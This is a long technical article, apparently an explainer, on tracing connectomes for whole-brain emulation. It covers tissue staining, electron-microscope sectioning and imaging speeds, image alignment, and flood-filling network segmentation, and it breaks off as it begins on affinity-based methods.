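# Tracing the connectome for whole-brain emulation: methods, costs and the limits that come next

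## What a connectome is and why brain emulation needs one

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and of the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The builders of an emulation need a connectome to know which neurons connect to which. Every complete connectome so far has come from a laborious process in which researchers cut dead tissue into very thin layers, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from image to image.

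In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) use "connectome" only for a map of an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain. Others also use the word for a map of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue.

### Neurons and their wiring

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Thin branches called neurites grow out of its cell body. In mammals, these divide fairly cleanly into dendrites, which usually receive signals, and an axon, which branches many times and sends signals out. Where an axon touches another neuron's dendrite, the two may form a synapse. The gap between their membranes at a synapse is only 10 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, according to *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks*. The axon's side contains clusters of vesicles, tiny spheres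 full of the chemical transmitter that crosses the gap. In flies, axons and dendrites are less distinct, and Dorkenwald and colleagues describe most neurites as having both sending and receiving sites.

Axons are very thin for their length. The finest are about 100 nanometres across. *Towards higher sensitivity and stability of axon diameter estimation with diffusion-weighted MRI* reports a median diameter of 0.49 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the mouse corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain. *Multi-Scale Light-Sheet Fluorescence Microscopy for Fast Whole Brain Imaging* reports that the axons of ten neurons traced from the front of the mouse cortex averaged 95 millimetres in total length, with about 200 branches each, and that some came close to 200 millimetres. An axon half a micrometre thick and 95 millimetres long, scaled up to the thickness of a garden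 hose, would be nearly four kilometres long.

Axons can also extend far from their cell bodies. One cortical neuron in *A platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of individual neurons* had branches spanning nearly the full width and height of the mouse brain and about half its length. A small block of tissue therefore contains many pieces of axon whose cell bodies lie outside it, and even careful tracing within the block cannot show where those pieces came from.

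*SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* estimates that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds at least 4 kilometres of axon, about 1 kilometre of dendrite and about a billion synapses. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than 200 to 300 nanometres, or around 1,000 nanometres along its line of sight. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* gives these limits as the reason dense mapping has relied on electron microscopes.

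An electron microscope resolves the membranes but shows only one thin section at a time, and Abbott, Bock and colleagues point out in *The Mind of a Mouse* that no single section contains a complete neuron. An axon that runs across a section appears in it as a small outline among thousands of similar ones. To follow the axon, a person or a program has to find the same outline in each successive section. One widely used set of fly brain images has sections 40 nanometres thick. At that thickness, following 95 millimetres of axon would take about 2.4 million steps.

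### Emulation as against simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may not reproduce the internal processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

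Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

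The distinction separates kinds of model and does not determine how good a given model is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings from the living animal. They count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. Their scale for connectivity runs from random or artificial connections, through statistical rules of increasing complexity, to a complete connectome with verified synapses.

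A wiring diagram greatly reduces how much a modeller has to guess. In the female fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses among 134,181 neurons. Those neurons could form some 18 billion ordered pairs, so roughly one possible connection in 6,700 exists at that strength, and a modeller without the map would have to work out which ones.

Without a connectome, researchers have to make up the connections between neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in Shanghai that ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan far too coarse to show single cells, so it did not match any actual brain's. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than the real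 number.

A much smaller model, built in Berkeley the same year, used the fly's real wiring. Researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. The resulting firing patterns resembled recordings from live flies reasonably well, but the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. This is evidence that wiring carries a lot of the information about function, but it doesn't show that wiring carries all of it. Data on synaptic strengths, hormones and much else have to come from other measurements.

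With present methods, researchers cannot skip the map and simply record what every neuron does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best results cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. A living brain moves, and experimenters have limited time with it and limited access to it, whereas fixed tissue can sit under a microscope for years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore regard mapping a mammal's wiring as difficult but not subject to the physical limits that hold back whole-brain recording.

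Experience changes the connections between neurons, and Abbott and colleagues infer that much of what an animal has learned probably lies in the details of its own wiring. If they are right, an emulation meant to preserve a specific animal's memories would need that animal's connectome rather than a typical one.

### The stages, from tissue to model

The work runs in roughly this order, though some methods alternate cutting with imaging and projects often look for synapses before proofreading ends.

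1. Fix and stain: chemicals preserve the structure of the dead brain, and a heavy metal such as osmium makes its membranes visible to electrons.
2. Cut: a machine slices the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick, or an ion beam mills a block away layer by layer.
3. Image: electron microscopes photograph every layer.
4. Align: software stacks the images and shifts and warps them until each neurite meets its continuation in the next layer.
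5. Segment: a neural network assigns every voxel, the smallest cube of the three-dimensional image, to one cell.
6. Join fragments: more software links the traced pieces into larger pieces of neuron, a step known as agglomeration.
7. Proofread: people, or programs, find and correct the mistakes in the automatic tracing.
8. Find synapses: another network marks the contacts and records which neuron sends and which receives.
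9. Build a model: programmers turn the diagram into equations and fit the missing quantities to recordings of activity.

### Splits and merges

Software that traces neurons from one brain slice to the next makes two basic mistakes. In a split error, it labels parts of one neuron as two neurons. In a merge error, it labels two touching neurons as one.

Virtual Fly Brain's *EM Imaging and Reconstruction* (2026), a guide for users of fly connectomes, explains that a split divides one neuron's connections between two objects in the wiring diagram, while a merge adds connections that the animal does not have. The damage depends heavily on where the error falls. Suppose neuron A receives input from ten neurons and sends output to ten others, and its neighbour B does the same with twenty different neurons. The true diagram then has 100 routes from an input through A to an output, and another 100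 through B. A split at the tip of one of A's branches might lose a single synapse, but a split where the axon leaves the cell body removes all 100 of A's routes. If the software merges A with B, the merged object has 20 inputs and 20 outputs, and therefore 400 routes, and a running model would send signals along the 200 that are false as well as the 200 that are real.

### How far the maps reach

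The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and was made entirely by hand. The next adult animal with complicated behaviour to be mapped was the fruit fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped a female brain in 2024, and in June 2026 *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* added a female brain and ventral nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord) from one animal. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) first described the male central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and formal publication followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The first map of a vertebrate brain is close to completion. *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia with Harvard and Google, has a draft map of a six-day-old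 zebrafish whose activity the team had recorded beforehand.

| Nervous system | Neurons | State of the map in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, in about ten datasets | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Adult fly, female brain | 139,255 | Complete | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult fly, female brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | Nearly complete; some neurons only roughly proofread | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
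| Adult fly, male central nervous system | 166,691 | Complete | Berg and colleagues |
| Larval zebrafish brain | about 140,000 | Draft; proofreading under way | Janelia |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | about 120,000 | Automatic tracing of the whole block; proofreading of a small fraction | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Whole mouse brain | about 70 million | None; current efforts aim at 10 cubic millimetres, 2–3 percent of the brain | Schons; Zanichelli and colleagues |
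| Whole human brain | about 86 billion | None, and out of reach for now | Januszewski and Jain |

The fly connectomes described as complete account for neurons far better than for synapses. For the male fly, Berg and colleagues are confident that they have essentially every traceable neuron. Their software also detected 312 million synaptic contacts, but only 40.1 percent of these, about 125 million, have both the sending and receiving sides on proofread neurons. Most of the rest are on twigs that were wrongly split from their neurons and that nobody has reattached. Dorkenwald and colleagues report much the same for the female brain. They argue that the map still catches nearly all the large connections, those of more than nine synapses, because a strong connection can still be detected when a few contacts are missing. An emulation that depended on weak connections would start from a poor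 record of them.

Moving from a fly brain to a mouse brain increases the work of tracing by more than the increase in neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a female fly's brain, and each has much more wire. The traced neurites in that fly brain total about 149 metres, while one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds at least 5 kilometres of axon and dendrite, more than thirty times as much. If the rest of the mouse brain were as dense as the cortex, the total would be on the order of 2,500 kilometres, about 17,000 times the length in the fly brain. Tracing errors occur along neurites, so length is a better guide to the work than the number of cells. Moving from mouse to human multiplies the number of neurons alone by about another 1,200.

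### What "tracing" costs

Researchers who call tracing the bottleneck of connectomics may mean either the computing that segments the images or the human labour that corrects the segmentation. Labour dominates the older estimates. The adult fly maps each took 33 to 44 person-years of proofreading. According to Schons, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion for humans to proofread.

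The question is how much human correction a map still needs after the software has run to be accurate enough for an emulation, and which stage would set the limit if that correction became cheap. Opinion on the first part has been changing. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the latest software had cut the cost of proofreading cubic-millimetre blocks to about that of imaging them, but the same report still listed proofreading as an important bottleneck for mammalian neurons. A year later Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google builds some of that software, wrote that even a fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

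## Preparing, cutting and imaging the tissue

The amount of correction a map needs depends a good deal on the quality of the images the tracing software uses. Some of the errors that people spend hours fixing begin months earlier, when a section folds or is lost, or when the stain doesn't reach part of the tissue.

### Fixing and staining

*A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits* (Yin, Brittain and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Allen Institute in Seattle prepared and imaged its cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The team pumped a mixture of two fixatives, 2.5 percent paraformaldehyde and 1.25 percent glutaraldehyde, through the mouse's heart. The blood vessels carry the fixatives close to every cell, where they bind proteins together and hold the cells in place before they decay. The team then cut the brain with a vibrating blade into slices at least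 a millimetre thick and left the slices in fixative for another 12 to 48 hours.

Brain tissue consists mostly of light atoms, which scatter electrons about equally, so unstained membranes are hardly visible. Osmium binds to the fats in membranes and darkens them, but a single dose gives too little contrast for fast imaging. The Allen team therefore treated the slices with osmium and ferricyanide, added a linking molecule that lets more osmium attach to the first layer, and finished with salts of uranium and lead. They then soaked the tissue in resin and hardened it into a black plastic block that a diamond knife could slice.

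The stain diffuses in from the surface, and diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a slice twice as thick takes about four times as long, and its middle may still come out pale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, samples one millimetre thick now give reliable results, but staining a whole mouse brain in one piece is a separate problem. The stained block is opaque, so a team that wants a particular region needs a way to see inside. Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, used an X-ray scan to find their part of the mouse hippocampus before cutting.

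### Cutting sections or milling the block

A machine cut the block of visual cortex into more than 26,500 sections, each 40 nanometres thick. Cutting a cubic millimetre this way takes about a week. The machine laid the sections on GridTape, a plastic tape with a row of holes, each covered by a film thin enough for electrons to pass through. A barcode beside each hole identifies the section. One reel holds 5,500 sections, so a microscope can run for weeks without anyone opening it.

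Tape of this kind suits a transmission electron microscope, which sends a broad beam through the section and photographs the whole field of view at once. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across a surface and measures the electrons that come back, one pixel at a time. It can image sections on a solid support such as a silicon wafer. The 2026 review *Advances in multiscale myelin imaging* says that scanning microscopy has lower resolution than transmission microscopy, but that sections on a solid support survive repeated imaging better.

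Either way, the laboratory keeps its sections and can photograph them again, but the sections need a lot of handling. Sections this thin crack, fold and occasionally get lost, and each one stretches a little differently.

A scanning microscope can also image the face of an uncut block. In serial block-face imaging, a diamond knife inside the vacuum chamber shaves off a layer of 25 to 100 nanometres, the microscope scans the fresh surface, and the cycle repeats. The block stays on its mount, so successive images start out nearly aligned and there are no loose sections that could fold. But the knife destroys each layer after it is scanned, so the team can't rescan a layer if its image was out of focus.

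Focused-ion-beam milling replaces the knife with a beam of ions, usually gallium, which removes 5 to 20 nanometres at a time. The layers are thin enough to give voxels with equal sides, which helps tracing because an axon running along the cutting direction appears in as much detail as one running across it. Large samples are harder to mill. According to the primer *Volume electron microscopy*, the ion beam loses energy as it works down the face of the block, which limits the depth it can cut precisely. The Janelia group therefore first cut fly brains into slabs 20 micrometres thick with a heated knife. Large runs also last many months, and the milled face can become uneven and need flattening partway through.

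### How fast each machine works

*Imaging a 1 mm3 Volume of Rat Cortex Using a MultiBeam SEM* (2016) estimated that the fastest single-beam scanning microscope would need about six years to image one cubic millimetre with 4-nanometre pixels. Block-face and focused-ion-beam machines also image with a single beam and have to stop imaging while they cut.

Multi-beam scanning electron microscopes scan many small patches of tissue at once, one with each beam. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* describes a machine with 61 beams spaced 12 micrometres apart. Software merges the 61 patches into a hexagonal image about 100 micrometres wide, with up to 500 million pixels. Harald Hess of Janelia told The Scientist, in *The Expansion of Volume Electron Microscopy*, that slicing and imaging a fly larva's brain, which had taken over a year, could now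 be done in under a month.

Manufacturers and laboratories usually quote the speed during exposure, which can greatly overstate how fast a machine collects images over time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a 91-beam machine can collect 3.6 billion pixels per second in bursts, but averages only 100 to 200 million over months of continuous operation. Sample changes, stage movements and breakdowns account for the difference.

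The transmission microscopes at the Allen Institute show a similar gap. Each recorded 500 million pixels per second in bursts, but 100 million once stage movement and focusing were included. Yin and colleagues also estimated that one machine with their newer camera, running 65 percent of the time, would need 525 days to image a cubic millimetre. At their resolution that volume contains about 1.6 × 10^15 voxels, so the average over those 525 days would be about 34 million per second, a third of the 100 million figure. The team needed five microscopes to finish in about six months.

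Much of the time a transmission microscope loses is spent moving the stage, which takes about a tenth of a second per picture. Later machines move the stage less often by steering the electron beam to several positions between movements. With a three-by-three grid of positions, this eliminates eight of every nine stage movements. Microscopes of this type have reached a net 300 million pixels per second, and Zheng and colleagues used one to image their hippocampus volume.

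A 91-beam microscope imaging 30-nanometre sections with 4-nanometre pixels would finish a cubic millimetre in four to eight months at the long-run speeds above, two to four times as fast as one of the 2020 transmission machines. It also costs far more. Yin and colleagues bought used 1980s microscopes for about $125,000 each and spent a similar amount on upgrades, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues put advanced instruments at $0.5 million to $10 million. Several old transmission microscopes may be the better buy for a laboratory with enough floor space.

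### Combining ion beams with many electron beams

Ion milling removes thin, even layers and multi-beam microscopes image quickly, but the two are hard to combine. Janelia's *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* explains that multi-beam machines need wide, flat samples, while a focused ion beam can only mill a small face. Janelia therefore cut the tissue into sections 100 nanometres to 1 micrometre thick and spread them over a silicon wafer. A multi-beam microscope images every section on the wafer, a broad ion beam removes a few nanometres from all of them together, and the cycle repeats.

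Thick sections are easier to handle, and at 1 micrometre a cubic millimetre needs 1,000 cuts instead of 25,000. But the method keeps some of the risks of the two methods it combines. Milling permanently destroys each layer, and software still has to join the bottom of one thick section to the top of the next. Losing a thick section would also leave a much wider gap than losing a thin one.

This family of methods, called IBEAM-mSEM, produced the mouse cortex volume on which Google tested PATHFINDER, a system that automates much of the correction of tracing errors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the images as high-quality and leave open whether the results will hold for other kinds of imaging. Some of PATHFINDER's advantage over earlier systems could therefore come from the microscope.

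The times in the table are for one machine and one cubic millimetre. The times for multi-beam machines are calculated from the long-run speeds given by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Method | Layer | Time per cubic millimetre | After a bad image | Known datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission microscopy of sections on tape | 40–45 nm | About 525 days in 2020; less with beam steering | Photograph the section again | Mouse visual cortex; mouse hippocampus; female fly nerve cord |
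| Serial block-face imaging | 25–100 nm | Six years or more with one beam, on 2016 figures | Layer lost | Block of rat entorhinal cortex, 0.05 mm³ |
| Focused-ion-beam milling | 5–20 nm | Six years or more with one beam, on 2016 figures | Layer lost | Part of a female fly brain; male fly central nervous system |
| Multi-beam scanning of collected sections | 30–50 nm | Four to eight months | Photograph the section again | Human temporal cortex |
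| Ion milling with multi-beam scanning | About 10 nm | Two to four months, plus milling | Layer lost | Mouse cortex volume used for PATHFINDER |

The images of the complete female fly brain came from an older kind of transmission electron microscope with four cameras, using sections mounted on individual grids. Imaging the brain took 16 months, according to *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy*. None of these methods has yet imaged much more than a cubic millimetre, which *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* gives as the limit for electron microscopy so far.

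### Counting the voxels

A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. If each voxel is 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels and the whole brain about 5 × 10^17. One machine averaging 200 million voxels per second would take about 79 years to record them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty machines would take about four years.

The count is very sensitive to voxel size, because halving the side of a cube multiplies the number by eight.

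| Voxel size | Voxels in 500 mm³ | Years for one machine at 200 million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 × 8 nm | 9.8 × 10^17 | 155 |
| 4 × 4 × 40 nm | 7.8 × 10^17 | 124 |
| 10 × 10 × 10 nm | 5.0 × 10^17 | 79 |
| 15 × 15 × 15 nm | 1.5 × 10^17 | 23 |
| 20 × 20 × 20 nm | 6.3 × 10^16 | 10 |

Researchers usually say that imaging synapses requires voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres, a range over which imaging time varies eightfold. At 20 nanometres, an axon 100 nanometres thick is five voxels across, and the gap at a synapse fits inside one voxel. Coarse images can still be good enough for tracing. Zheng and colleagues imaged hippocampal tissue with 3-nanometre pixels but segmented it at 18 nanometres, with 36 times fewer pixels per section. Imaging directly at 18 nanometres might not have worked, because averaging many fine pixels reduces noise. Finding synapses and the vesicles inside them may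 also require the finer images.

Voxel counts also don't reflect voxel shape. A voxel of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres has less volume than a 10-nanometre cube, but it is four times as long in the cutting direction. A thin axon running parallel to the sections may appear in only two or three of them, however sharp each image is.

### Stitching and aligning

Imaging a single section of the mouse visual cortex took more than 5,000 photographs with the first cameras and about 2,600 with the later ones. Neighbouring photographs, or tiles, overlap by 9 to 13 percent so that software can find the same features in both. *A scalable and modular automated pipeline for stitching* describes the usual order, in which the program corrects lens distortion, joins the tiles of each section, roughly aligns the sections with one another, and then refines the alignment.

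Small stitching errors are easy to miss. *Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy* (Popovych, Macrina and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the images of the female fly brain and found substantial errors in 2,871 of its 7,050 sections. A section counted if at least 1 percent of its tile pairs were off by 40 nanometres or more, about twice the thickness of a cell membrane. The errors directly affected less than 1 percent of the total area, mostly near the edge of the tissue.

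Aligning one section with the next is harder because the tissue in the two images differs. A neurite running at an angle should move a little between sections. If a program forces every outline to match the one before, it straightens the neurite and distorts the cell. Older programs picked a limited number of matching points and stretched the rest of the image smoothly between them. That works across most of a section but fails at a crack or fold, where neighboring points in the image have to move in opposite directions.

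If a vibrating knife leaves striped scratches on two consecutive sections, a program can match the stripes instead of the cells.

Popovych and colleagues dealt with both problems by training neural networks. One network converts each image into a simplified version. Training rewards the network when the simplified versions of two neighbouring sections differ before alignment and match afterwards. Scratches and dust rarely appear in the same place on neighbouring sections, so the network learns to suppress them and keep the cells. A second network predicts how far each pixel has to move, first on coarse images and then on finer ones. The program then adjusts those movements to reduce the sum of the squared difference between the two simplified images and a penalty for uneven stretching. It switches the penalty off at cracks and folds, which a third network has marked.

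The program aligns each section with several earlier ones and takes the median movement at every pixel, so that one bad section doesn't spoil those after it. With three earlier sections, a mistake has to occur at the same spot in two of them before it spreads. The program also divides the stack into blocks that many computers can align at once. It then joins the blocks and lets each joining correction fade out over the next hundred or so sections, since the corrections would otherwise build up and warp the tissue.

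Every section of the mouse visual cortex had many cracks and folds, and some displaced the tissue by as much as 10 micrometres, a hundred times the width of the finest axons. An early version of the method corrected these well enough for automatic tracing to succeed. The work took 230 hours on about 1,200 graphics processors.

### How faults in the images become tracing errors

Tracing software determines whether two outlines belong to the same neuron mostly from their immediate surroundings. If one section is 150 nanometres out of place, a thin axon's outline no longer overlaps its continuation, and the software splits the axon there. If the outline lands on a neighbouring axon, the software may merge the two. Every thin neurite passing through the displaced area faces the same risk, so a single misalignment can cause errors in the tracing of hundreds of neurons.

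Popovych and colleagues estimated that in the original alignment of the fly brain, 3.31 percent of the tissue area did not match the next section properly. Someone following a neurite straight through the stack would meet a misalignment about every 30 sections, or 1.2 micrometres. The team's new alignment cut the share to 0.06 percent and raised the average distance between misalignments to about 67 micrometres. (Zanichelli and colleagues give the 0.06 percent as a share of image pairs, but it is a share of area.) These distances are only a rough guide, because real misalignments cluster and thick neurites can be traced across many of them.

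Popovych and colleagues report that misalignment can be the dominant cause of errors in automatic tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues rely on them for the stronger claim that it is "a dominant cause". The fly figures make this plausible for older datasets, but the ranking changes once alignment improves. In the hippocampus dataset that Zheng and colleagues aligned with neural networks, runs of missing sections were the leading cause of segmentation errors.

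The team had lost 39 of 2,048 sections, and the longest gap was five in a row, or 225 nanometres. Across that gap, a neurite running at 45 degrees moves sideways by 225 nanometres, more than twice the width of the thinnest axons. An isolated missing section does much less harm because the outlines on either side of it usually still overlap. Even so, when the team proofread two regions around the five-section gap, they could follow more than 95 percent of the pieces across it, and the rest ended there. The missing sections therefore mostly meant more work for the team, with little of the map lost.

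Faults in staining and cutting cause errors in tracing. Where a membrane is faint, the software may miss the boundary between two cells and will tend to merge them. A fold hides a strip of tissue, and a crack can remove one, so traced neurites stop at the edge of the gap. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* names folds, unclear membranes and alignment errors as the most pressing technical limits on automatic segmentation in its dataset. Users of that dataset had already made more than a million manual corrections.

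### What to check before tracing

It is best to catch a bad image while the section is still in the microscope. The Allen Institute's software scored the focus of every tile, checked that each tile overlapped its neighbours correctly, and stopped the machine when too many sections failed. The team re-imaged about 10 percent of the sections, and the automatic checks had caught over 90 percent of the faulty ones. With a block-face or ion-milling machine, the same checks have to finish before the next cut.

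After alignment, the stack needs to be checked from the side, where neurites should cross the layers in smooth lines. No one can inspect a petabyte by eye, so Popovych and colleagues divided 1,000 sections of the fly brain into squares about 2 micrometres wide and measured how strongly each square correlated with the one in the next section. A low score marked a possible misalignment. In the new alignment, 0.51 percent of the area scored below the threshold, but experts who examined a sample of those places found only about one in eight misaligned. The rest were mostly scratches, changes in brightness or neurites that really did shift position quickly from layer to layer.

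A list of missing sections should record how many are missing in a row as well as the total, because 39 scattered losses would do far less damage than 39 consecutive ones. Staining needs checking at the centre of the block as well as near its surface, where it is usually best. It also makes sense to test the segmentation on a few small regions, including some of the worst-looking ones, before paying to process everything. The Allen Institute team found some bad sections only during later processing or segmentation, and could photograph them again because it still had the tape.

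## Tracing neurons by machine: flood-filling networks and the alternatives

Once a team has aligned its images, software has to assign every voxel to one cell. *A distribution-aware semi-supervised pipeline for cost-effective neuron segmentation* sorts the programs that do this into two types. Boundary-based programs detect membranes throughout the image and then group the voxels between them. Object-based programs start from a point inside one neuron and extend the labelled region outwards until it fills the cell. Flood-filling networks, which a team at Google began developing in 2015, are object-based. They made far fewer errors than earlier programs but needed much more computing, and boundary-based programs have since matched them on some measures.

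### How a flood-filling network traces a neuron

*Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method using images of a songbird's brain with voxels of 10 × 10 × 20 nanometres. The method is based on a convolutional neural network, a program that computes each output voxel from the input voxels around it, with weights set by training on labelled examples.

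The network works on a small box of 33 × 33 × 17 voxels, its field of view, which is about a third of a micrometre on each side. For each voxel, it receives the brightness of the image and the current estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the voxel belongs to the neuron being traced. These probabilities form the mask, and the network outputs an updated mask for the same box. On average the box contains parts of two or three cells, and the mask indicates which one is being traced. The mask also carries forward the results of earlier passes as the box moves along a neurite.

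A run goes as follows.

1. The program picks a seed, a point as far as possible from anything that looks like a boundary in the raw image. It sets the mask to 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else.
2. The network processes the box around the seed, and the program writes the new mask onto a canvas that covers the whole block of tissue.
3. The program checks six small faces around the centre of the box, 8 voxels away within the section and 4 voxels away across sections. If the highest mask value on a face is at least 0.9, that voxel joins a queue of places to visit.
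4. The box moves to the next place in the queue that it has not yet visited, and the network runs again on the image and the updated mask.
5. When the queue is empty, the program turns every voxel with a mask value of at least 0.9 into one object and starts again from another seed.

For example, an axon 100 nanometres thick might run from left to right, with the seed at x = 100. The first pass fills in the axon from x = 84 to x = 116, the width of the field of view. Four of the six faces lie outside the thin axon, so their mask values stay near 0.05. The values reach 0.97 at the x = 108 face and 0.94 at the x = 92 face, so both positions join the queue. The box moves to x = 108, fills the axon as far as x = 124, and adds x = 116 to the queue. The face at x = 100 also has a high value, but the box has already been there.

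The program next takes x = 92 from the queue. Just to the left of this position the axon narrows and its membrane is faint, so the highest value on the face at x = 84 is only 0.6. The program adds nothing to the queue, and tracing stops on that side. It continues on the right, 80 nanometres at a time, until the axon leaves the block and the queue is empty. The result is a split error, because the rest of the axon on the left stays unassigned until another seed lands in it and then becomes a separate object.

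Another rule prevents some merges but causes some splits. If one pass has put a voxel below 0.5, later passes can lower its value but can't raise it. Suppose a neighbouring axon touches this one, and the network first gives the neighbour's voxels 0.3 and on a later pass 0.95. The program keeps the 0.3. Januszewski and colleagues chose this rule because merges take people much more effort to repair than splits.

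### Training the network and combining several runs

The training data came from 33 small volumes, about 131 million voxels in all, in which people had marked every neurite. Each training example was a box of 49 × 49 × 25 voxels, large enough for the field of view to take one step in any direction. The target was 0.95 for voxels in the same neuron as the central voxel and 0.05 for all others. After every step, the training program computed the loss

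−Σ [m log v + (1 − m) log(1 − v)],

where v is the network's value for a voxel, m is the target, and the sum runs over the field of view. For a voxel that belongs to the neuron, a prediction of 0.95 adds about 0.20 to the loss and a prediction of 0.05 adds about 2.85. The program then changed the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The second step of each example started from the mask that the network had produced in the first, so the network trained on its own unfinished and sometimes faulty masks.

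Most boxes drawn at random would be centred on a thick neurite, so the team sorted the examples into 17 classes by how much of the box the target neuron filled, and drew equally from each class. Eight of the classes covered neurites that filled less than a tenth of the box, which gave thin axons and the necks of dendritic spines much more weight than random sampling would have.

On a test volume with about a millimetre of hand-traced neurites, the flood-filling network traced 98.5 percent of the path correctly and made no merges. The best of the older pipelines traced 96.3 percent correctly, with merges affecting 1.7 percent. For every method, the team reported the version that scored best on this volume, so all the scores somewhat overstate accuracy. Accuracy also varied considerably between saved versions of the flood-filling network.

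Later versions reduced merges further by combining several segmentations. *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation* (Sheridan, Nguyen et al., 2022) describes the method, which runs networks at different image scales and then takes an "oversegmentation consensus". Two voxels stay in the same object only if every run puts them together. The consensus therefore separates axons P and Q if any run keeps them apart, but it also keeps any split that a single run makes within P. Running the coarse scales first makes the process about five times faster, because large objects don't need the finest images.

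The consensus leaves many fragments, and the program then has to join those that belong together. According to the review *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019), the flood-filling method uses the same network for this step. The program takes a small block around the place where two fragments meet and runs the network from a seed in each. If each run grows into the other fragment, the two probably belong to one neuron.

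### Expected run length and the songbird result

Jain and Januszewski (2018), in *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude*, explain expected run length, the measure the Google team devised to track its progress. It is the average distance one can follow a neuron from a random point before meeting a mistake. To compute it, one takes the length of the correctly traced piece containing each point and averages over all points. If correct pieces of length l₁, l₂ and so on make up a total length L, the expected run length is (l₁² + l₂² + …) / L.

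If the software splits a single 100-micrometre axon in the middle, the score is 50 micrometres. If it splits the axon 10 micrometres from one end, the score is (10² + 90²) / 100, or 82 micrometres. If it instead attaches a tiny piece of another neuron to the axon, the whole axon counts as wrong and the score is zero.

*High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* (2018) reported the Google team's songbird result. According to the abstract on Google Research's *Neural mapping* page, the mean error-free path was 1.1 millimetres, about ten times longer than earlier programs had managed on the same images, with four merges in 97 millimetres of test neurites. The cortical axons that researchers have traced through the whole mouse brain averaged 95 millimetres, so even at the songbird merge rate, an axon of average length would contain about four merges.

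Schmidt, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *RoboEM*, object that tests like this one start from cell bodies. In a small block, most of the neurite attached to a cell body is dendrite, which is thick and easy to trace, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on thin axons. In a human dataset, they found that testing only axons with a cell body inside the block understated the errors on randomly chosen axons by a factor of four to five.

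Expected run length is also an unstable measure. Sheridan and colleagues scored a finished flood-filling segmentation of the songbird volume against 97 millimetres of hand-traced neurites and got an expected run length of only 16.7 micrometres. They had only one segmentation and didn't know how its makers had tuned it. They warn that absolute values are probably not comparable between volumes of different size, and that a merge with a tiny fragment can wipe out a long neuron's score even if a person could fix it quickly. The 1.1 millimetres is best read as a sign of how much the method improved on its predecessors in 2018, and can't serve as an error rate for planning to trace a mouse brain.

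### Predicting which voxels belong together

The main rival to flood-filling processes all the neurons in a block at once, using a network that predicts affinities. *SimCP-NS* defines an affinity as the probability that a voxel and its next neighbour along one axis belong to the same neuron, so each voxel gets three affinities, one per axis.

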